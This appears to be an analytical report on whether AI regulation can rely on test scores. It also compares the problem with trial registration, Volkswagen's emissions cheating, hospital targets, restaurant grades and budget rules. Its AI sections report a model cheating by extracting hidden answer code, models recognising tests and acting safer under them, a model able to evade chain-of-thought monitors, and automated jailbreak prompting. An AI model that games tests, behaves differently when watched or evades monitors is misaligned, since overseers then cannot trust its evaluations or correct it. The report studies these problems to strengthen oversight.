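The study also gives an example of measurement working well. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, and benchmarks for excessive caution detected this. A regulator that measured only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused to answer anything. Publishing limits on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests would prevent that.

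### What a model did and what it could do

A test shows what a model did with particular instructions, tools and time. A determined user may get more out of the model. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability, and how well they do it can determine whether the model appears dangerous.

AILuminate's prompts represent users who ask directly for something harmful or use simple misleading explanations, not experts who adjust each attempt to the model's last answer. Ghosh and colleagues say that such experts would get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against another, so a fixed list of prompts may also rank two models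 in the wrong order.

Persistence alone can greatly increase a user's chance of getting dangerous help from a model. If the model gives such help in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Testers who asked each question only once would report a 99% success rate for the safeguards. That figure would be accurate for single attempts, but it would be a poor measure of how well the safeguards stop the persistent user the regulator was worried about.

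Small choices in test design can change results even when nobody is trying to defeat a safeguard. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older testing project that had shown models a few worked examples before each question. On four benchmarks that required answers in an exact form, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. The comparison covered only three models, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows that a change in test format can look like a change in ability.

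Capability tests are much better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't. A model that helps a novice complete a dangerous task has the capability, but a model that fails to help may have it too, because the evaluator may not have tried the right approach. A developer that must add expensive safeguards once its model crosses a threshold also has a reason not to try hard. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the minimum effort it expects, such as the number of expert hours and attempts, the tools the model must have, and whether evaluators must test it with its safeguards removed. A claim that a model falls below the threshold would then mean that evaluators made at least that much effort and didn't find the capability.

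### When the scoring rule decides the result

Changing one scoring rule can produce very different results, even when evaluators agree on the tasks and run them competently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model can complete half the time.

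Sol often cheated. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
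|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of the rules but not under the one METR normally uses. Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the intended work, but finding a way around a task's restrictions is itself a potentially dangerous skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

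METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's highest threshold for AI systems that improve themselves, because other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may well be sound, but it depends on expert judgement of several pieces of evidence, and nobody could have reached it by comparing a score with a published limit. To use the score, a regulator would at least have to settle the rule on cheating before the test. Otherwise the developer and its critics could each choose the figure they preferred.

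### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Benchmarks can also contain plain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for some time a standard test of how well AI models write software. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

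Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 had no faults, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The best published score was 80.9%, so problems that no model could fairly solve may have made up most of the apparent room for improvement.

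Some models solved programming tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The tasks came from public software projects, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of the tasks or their original solutions. A rising score could therefore mean that models had become better programmers or that they had seen more of the answers.

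OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgements, found 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249. Some tasks had tests so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. Engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

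The audits show that experts can find and correct mistakes in a benchmark. They also show the risk of writing a particular benchmark into law. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation in a blog post, but a legislature might need years to replace a faulty test, and a company that benefited from that test could object. It would be safer for the law to state the property that matters and let a technical body choose, audit and replace the tests.

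### Scoring agents that act over many steps

The code an agent writes to solve a programming problem can be checked, but other agents work for days on tasks with no single right answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in an office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money.

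When an AI agent runs a shop, it's hard to say which action an evaluator should count as the failure, because discounts that are each a sensible way to win a customer can together ruin the business. Scoring the final result avoids this problem, but then a model that made a profit by deceiving its customers would pass. The result also may not carry over to other places. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly, although robustness comes closest.

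Two agents with the same error rate could do very different amounts of harm, so counting mistakes at each step isn't enough to judge an agent's safety. If an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. It may notice and correct most of its mistakes, but a single deleted database could be impossible to recover.

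Repeating long tasks also takes a lot of resources. If an evaluator can do only 30 runs and none fails, the failure rate per run could still be about 10%. Technical success is also only part of what matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance but only 30% covered human-centred evaluation.

Evaluators can score an agent on whether it takes a specific forbidden action. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments. According to the news site Forkast, the model carried out supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software supplied by others. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and put malware into code repositories. A simulation may not match real networks, but two observers could probably agree on whether an agent had done any of these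 things.

Tests can score agents, mainly on clearly defined actions and on tasks with a result that someone can check. Judging whether an agent behaved responsibly over a month is more like a performance review than a measurement. Criteria for agents should name specific actions wherever possible, such as entering a system without permission. For behaviour that can't be defined this way, a regulator would need people to read the records and explain their judgements.

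### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model behaving in roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that it is being tested. Carmakers have programmed vehicles to run cleaner during emissions tests, but a learned system could come to behave differently under test through training, without anyone intending it.

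In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. They trained models to read and apply written principles against such conduct, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

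The improvement may be smaller outside the tests, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. A regulator with a limit of 1% would have seen o3 go from failing to passing without knowing how much its behaviour in ordinary use had changed.

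The problem may be worse in more recent models. According to Forkast, Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

How much test recognition matters depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. In an invented example, a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 41% of tests, the measured rate is 0.59%, which is too low but still informative. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.01%, one hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Evaluators also have to estimate how often a model recognises tests from visible signs, usually in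 its written reasoning, so they could miss cases where it recognises a test without showing it.

Evaluators rely on that written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for much more than detecting awareness. For example, it can reveal that a model is planning to cheat before the model acts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the report as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also said that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

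Most of that evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed its reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, and said Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Forkast adds that monitors that looked only at the model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol.

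It is hard to know how reassuring the lower rate of violations is. METR noted that Sol's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more dangerous. But METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Better test results could therefore come from either a safer model or a more deceptive one. Evaluators need evidence from outside the test to tell which, and METR says this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

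### Public criteria with secret questions

One way to strengthen test evidence is to keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, the problem that Goodhart's law predicts. The criteria can still be public. AILuminate publishes its standard and a tenth of its 12,000 practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. The 12,000 official prompts come from the same pool but stay confidential, and MLCommons holds more in reserve to replace them. MLCommons also keeps the details of its AI evaluators secret, because a developer could use them to filter out the answers that would lose marks.

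Testing a model on new questions can confirm an earlier result as well as expose a false one. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting known software faults, and it got a perfect score. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 faults that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol. The new test was small, but its results made it less likely that memory alone explained the perfect score.

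Outsiders can't find mistakes in test questions that are kept secret. Engineers discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems and their tests. A body that sets secret tests could let independent reviewers read the current questions in confidence, and could publish old questions after replacing them. This would help developers and the public check whether the body was competent. These measures would do little about evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

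### Several testers and monitoring after release

A second team is most useful if it brings its own prompts and scoring method, because it can show how much the result depends on those choices. But the regulator has to say beforehand how it will combine the results. Suppose five teams each have an independent 20% chance of passing a bad model. If one pass is enough, the model has a 67% chance of being approved. If all five must pass it, the chance is about 1 in 3,000, but a good model is also more likely to fail.

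The extra teams also need to be free to publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It therefore warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare for any practical test. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, and a monitor that catches 30% of failures would find about 30 of them. Monitoring can also reveal uses that no test designer had imagined. OpenAI says it now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and that this takes a significant amount of computing power.

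Finding those 30 failures may still be difficult. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms on the same day. Somebody has to review them, and users may not want a company or a government to read their conversations. Monitoring also can't prevent a first disaster unless it can stop an action while it is happening. It is therefore best suited to frequent, moderate harms, which a developer can count and reduce.

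### Model internals and written safety arguments

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model as it produces an answer. This could show whether the model internally represents a situation as a test, even if it never writes that down. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test. This is evidence that an ordinary test can make a model look safer than it is, and researchers could not have obtained it from the model's answers alone. But they can interpret only a small part of what happens inside a large model, so finding nothing alarming doesn't prove that nothing is there. This research also requires access that developers rarely give to outsiders.

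None of these methods is enough by itself, but a safety case can combine them. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. A developer might argue that its chatbot won't help a novice build a biological weapon because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, its safeguards block most dangerous requests, and its monitors catch persistent users. The safety case would then have to state what these claims depend on. For instance, the first assumes that the evaluators tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities and that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

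Critics can challenge specific assumptions if the developer writes them down. Suppose the developer says that the model, the safeguards and the monitors each fail once in 100 attempts, so all three fail together only once in a million. This is true only if the failures are independent. If someone skilled enough to get dangerous knowledge out of the model has an even chance of defeating each of the other two protections, all three fail once in 400 attempts. A regulator that received only three good test scores might never notice that the failures were linked.

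A safety case can't make weak evidence strong, and a long document may give a false impression of rigour. OpenAI warns that faulty benchmarks can misrepresent safety cases. A safety case also relies partly on judgement rather than measurement, because someone has to decide whether its argument is convincing. Regulators can make that judgement more predictable by publishing the questions every safety case must answer and the findings that would invalidate it. For example, if a developer's argument assumed that its model rarely recognised tests, the developer would have to revise the argument after a result like Apollo's 41.1% before releasing the model more widely.

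## The record of other regulated fields

Medical researchers have long said in advance what would count as success. In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers name the main outcome by which they will judge a treatment. Carmakers, hospitals, restaurants and state governments have also had to meet public criteria, with more mixed results.

### Naming the outcome in advance

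A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help on any one of them. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and choose their main result afterwards, the chance that at least one looks favourable is about 40%. If they have to name one main outcome beforehand, the chance that it looks favourable is about 1 in 40. They still run the trial and collect the data themselves, but they can no longer pick the criterion that suits the results.

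*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

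Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to judge the trial by. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods.

The before-and-after comparison is weaker because registration began at the same time as the later period, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some other explanations. For instance, 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later treatments weren't tested against tougher alternatives. But ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80%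 of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

Their data also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so researchers must have registered these after they had started, possibly with some results already in hand. The 8% figure may also be unusually low, because 25 trials is a small sample and *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), which reviewed 120 very large trials, found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33 of them, or 28%.

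AI developers could register their tests in the same way, naming the benchmark, the scoring rule and the pass mark before they run anything. This would take little effort, and it would stop a developer from running 20 benchmarks and publishing the best three. However, a developer can run most benchmarks in a day or two and then register the ones it already knows its model will pass, whereas a heart trial takes years and can't be run in private beforehand. Registration would restrain AI developers much less than it restrains those who run heart trials, unless someone else chose the questions or ran the test.

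### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Before 2015, US regulators approved diesel cars based on laboratory tests. A car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments measured the pollutants in its exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen's diesels met the nitrogen oxide limit in these tests.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the instruments worked and that a diesel car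 could comply on the road.

After the researchers published their results in 2014, the California regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found they still broke the limit. The two agencies then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it could account for the difference.

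In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The company later pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Volkswagen faced a public limit, a measurement of compliance and the threat of large penalties, and it still cheated for years because it knew exactly how compliance would be measured. The university researchers caught it by measuring the same pollutant on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Evaluators of AI models have no equally simple way to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, although monitoring a model in ordinary use comes close. They would also need far more data than three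 cars provided, because the Volkswagens broke the limit on nearly every journey and a model may misbehave only rarely.

The regulators' power to withhold approval also mattered. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year, then confessed when it risked having no new diesel cars to sell.

US regulators responded by telling carmakers to expect extra tests in conditions they couldn't predict. The European Union added a road test to its approval process in 2017. It initially let new models emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, but has since tightened that allowance. Better measurement had shown that many carmakers were far from meeting the published limit, so governments had to renegotiate how much pollution to accept.

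Europe also had warnings. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted well over the limit. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised the Commission and national governments for doing too little about such evidence. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

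### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, hospitals and ambulance services in England received a public rating of zero to three stars each year. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as naming and shaming, with a few key targets counting heavily. Most of these concerned waiting times, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs.

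The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002. By the spring of 2004 the figure had fallen to 5.3%.

Some of the reported progress was false. Bevan and Hood report improvement on the key targets but suggest that hospitals manipulated data to meet some of them. Managers had also manipulated data before the star ratings. In 2001 the National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

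A hospital could also report its figures truthfully and still harm patients. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. One of its consultants told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their vision as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work.

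Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, identify two assumptions behind this way of running public services. One is that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and the other is that faulty measurement and gaming don't matter much. The Bristol case contradicts the first, and the altered waiting lists contradict the second. Surprise checks like those in Gujarat would have helped with the altered lists but found nothing wrong with Bristol's figures.

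Still, most of the improvement was probably real. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues later compared England with Scotland, which didn't impose the same targets and penalties. Waits fell more in England, and the researchers found no general sign that English hospitals had neglected work that the government monitored less closely. That is good evidence about the average hospital, though it doesn't rule out exceptions like the clinic in Bristol. The English record suggests that targets with some gaming are better than no targets.

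### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to require restaurants to display in their windows the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998, although each city in the county could decide when to adopt it. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

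In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than they would have with a B. Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors didn't control. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

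Nearly 30 other places, including New York City and South Korea, later introduced restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that someone cited the finding about illness in 61% of the public debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced that finding, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before grading began, largely because of contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Salmonella cases were already falling before 1998, and they also fell in counties that hadn't changed their grading. In 1998 they fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if the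 other southern counties had introduced grades, it showed the same benefit there.

They also found a fault in the statistical model, which is easiest to see when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. After 1998, food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both areas, while admissions for other digestive illnesses rose by 8 or 9%. The grades therefore seem to have made no difference. But the original model used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area, a fall of about 5%. Against that trend, food-related admissions in Los Angeles appeared to have fallen unusually fast and other admissions to have risen unusually fast, so the model estimated that the grades had reduced food-related admissions by about a quarter.

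The corrected model still showed a decline in Los Angeles compared with all the rest of California, though a smaller one. The decline was no longer statistically significant once Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, to the analysis.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. They accept that the decline in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but it was pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such an effect and didn't find one. Such an effect also couldn't explain why cases began to fall before grading began.

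The reanalysis doesn't show that grades are useless. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, so a single outbreak could change the total a great deal. Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier version of the paper that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Customers probably did respond to the grades, but nobody knows whether fewer of them fell ill.

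Restaurant grades may also be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be dependable. Grades that depend on the inspector can still influence where customers eat, but they will sometimes lead customers to choose the dirtier restaurant.

### Balanced budgets and bond markets

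Many American states have had balanced budget rules since the 1840s, and nearly all have one now. Most studies find that these rules reduce deficits and borrowing costs. However, no court held that a state had broken its rule until 2004 (Kelemen and Teo, 2014, *U.S. politicians adhere to balanced budget rules*). In *Law, Focal Points, and Fiscal Discipline*, Kelemen and Teo (2014) argue that politicians comply because they fear bond investors, rather than the courts, as is usually thought. A clear rule is a focal point that lets each investor judge when the others are likely to demand higher interest.

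State budget rules offer the nearest thing to a real-world test of Hadfield and Weingast's theory of coordinated punishment. The working-paper version of Kelemen and Teo (2013) adapts Morris and Shin's model of public information, treating the budget rule as the public signal. Suppose investors care equally about a state's finances and about what other investors will do. An investor then gives the public signal two-thirds of the weight if it is as precise as the investor's private estimate, but only one-third if it is a quarter as precise. A vague rule therefore makes investors rely more on their own estimates, so they are less likely to act together.

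To test this, Kelemen and Teo used 521 credit ratings of state bonds from 1990 to 1999. They scored each state's clarity from 0 to 5, based partly on whether it put all its spending in one bill and whether its revenue forecasts were binding. An existing index scored the strictness of each state's rule from 0 to 10. Among states with strict rules, the estimated chance of having the best credit rating rose from about 20% at the lowest clarity to 75% at the highest. Where rules were unclear, making them stricter lowered that chance.

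These results support clear rules, but they don't show that enforcement is unimportant. According to the working paper, clarity also helped where rules were lax, raising the chance of the best rating from 24% to just under 36%. But its reported coefficients imply that clarity improved ratings only in states that scored above roughly 7 for strictness, so clarity and strictness seem to have worked together.

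The clarity score also measures how openly a state budgets more than how clearly its balanced-budget rule is written. A well-run state might budget openly and earn a good rating even if investors ignored the rule.

Kelemen and Teo also discuss California in 2009. The legislature failed to pass a balanced budget, and the state ran short of cash and paid some of its bills with IOUs. Rating agencies downgraded it, and its borrowing costs rose to a record 1.72 percentage points above those of the safest state and local borrowers, or about $17 million more a year on every $1 billion borrowed. The state soon passed a balanced budget, and nobody had talked of going to court. The speed of the reaction fits the theory, but investors have good reason to charge more to any government that is paying with IOUs, whatever its budget rule.

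The European record shows that a clear numerical limit doesn't ensure compliance. The Stability and Growth Pact required countries to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, but Germany and France broke it in the 2000s without being punished. A 2012 treaty required countries to write a balanced-budget rule into national law and have their courts enforce it. But it defined balance over the business cycle and allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances". Kelemen and Teo predicted that the rule would fail because investors couldn't easily tell when a country had broken it. They also thought a new European bailout fund would make investors less worried about lending to governments in trouble.

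Bond investors are unusually willing to act as enforcers because charging a risky borrower more is already in their interest. Most of an AI developer's customers would lose by penalizing it on their own, so the closest equivalents in AI are probably insurers and lenders, who could charge a developer more after it crossed a published limit.

### Measurement, gaming and enforcement

The cases differ in who took the measurements, how the measured party could get around them, and who imposed consequences.

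| Case | Who measured | Main way around the measure | Who imposed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered heart trials | The researchers | Registering after seeing some results | Journals, which could refuse to publish |
| Volkswagen in the laboratory | Mostly the company | Software that recognised the test | Nobody, because the cars passed |
| Volkswagen on the road | University researchers, then regulators | None that worked | US regulators, by withholding approval |
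| English hospitals | The hospitals | Altered lists and neglected follow-ups | The government |
| Los Angeles restaurants | County inspectors | Lenient grading | Customers |
| US state budgets | The states, with rating agencies judging the results | Creative accounting | Bond investors |

Public criteria worked best when someone independent measured compliance, the outcome was hard to game and an enforcer was willing to act. The US case against Volkswagen met all three conditions once the road tests began. By 2011, independent researchers in Europe had measured an outcome that was hard to game, but governments did little with the results. English hospitals had an enforcer who was very willing to act but no independent measurement, and this combination produced both shorter waits and altered records.

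Six cases can't show how often public criteria succeed. Researchers are also more likely to study a scandal than a limit that has worked without trouble for decades. The heart trials are a partial exception to the pattern, since the trial researchers did their own measuring. But other scientists reviewed their work, and anyone could compare the published paper with a register.

In the Los Angeles dispute, hospital admissions were a good outcome to study because neither restaurants nor inspectors could easily alter them, but they were too rare to settle whether the grades worked. The worst harms from AI would be rarer still, so a regulator would have to rely on more frequent events, such as blocked attacks or failures that staff caught in time. Developers could hide most of those by not reporting them.

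## Surveys and negotiations: whether people agree on the criteria

Regulators can hold AI developers to criteria agreed in advance only if the people involved agree on them. Few AI criteria are as settled as the emissions limits in the Volkswagen case, where the company cheated on the tests but nobody disputed how much nitrogen oxide the rules allowed. Surveys and negotiations are the most direct evidence of how far people agree on criteria for AI.

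### From safety practices to thresholds

In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several colleagues surveyed experts about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. But experts could agree that developers should test for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on which capabilities count or how much of one is too much.

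Schuett then led a larger survey about thresholds for capabilities, computing power and risk (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI advisers, 166 took part. They rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts agreed most about the general qualities of a good threshold. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify it (an average of 1.56) and governments to be able to enforce it (1.46). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments set them alone (−0.42).

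The experts described what makes a good criterion but agreed much less about how to draw a threshold. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the largest neutral share for any statement. Opinions differed most on whether some thresholds should depend on the computing power used in training, and nearly as much on whether capability thresholds should determine when a developer pauses development. Most experts wanted companies to disclose a breach, but there was no agreement on what should happen next.

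People in the private sector were also cooler towards several rules that might bind their employers.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models that anyone can download | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Derive capability thresholds from an unacceptable level of risk | −0.08 | 0.70 |
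| Tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

These private-sector averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they come from only about a dozen people. The gap on downloadable models has a wide confidence interval, from 0.4 to 1.45. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey may have implied that they were. In a public consultation they ran alongside the survey, one participant objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

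### How much risk people will accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a 2025 survey that presented 933 Australians with numerical risk levels. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. Nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

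The aviation standard gives no single numerical limit for AI, because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If each conversation with a chatbot counts as one, and people hold 100 million conversations a day, the standard permits about three deaths a day, or 1,200 a year. If the standard is aviation's annual death toll, it permits 150 a year. If a flight corresponds to the release of a new model, a developer would have to show that the chance of a fatal disaster was below 1 in 30 million, and no existing test could show that. The 94% could include people who disagreed completely about which of these readings was right.

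Other questions gave explicit probabilities. Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Noetel, who helped run the survey, is probably right that Australians want stricter rules, since 72% thought the government should put managing risks before driving innovation. But it is hard to derive a limit from their answers. A risk of 0.5% is 150,000 times the aviation figure, so people who supported the delay may just have preferred it to something worse. If half the public refuses a 1% risk, a good part of the other half may be willing to take it. Respondents also gave up nothing by supporting a delay, whereas some of them would lose jobs or medical treatments in a real one.

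Experts who agreed on a limit might still disagree about whether a model exceeded it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions more than once and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. The panel estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

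Many other researchers are less alarmed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey of thousands of machine learning researchers in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI, so most gave a lower figure or none. In the paper's own survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't read the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. These surveys also define catastrophe differently, from a loss of $100 billion to the end of humanity.

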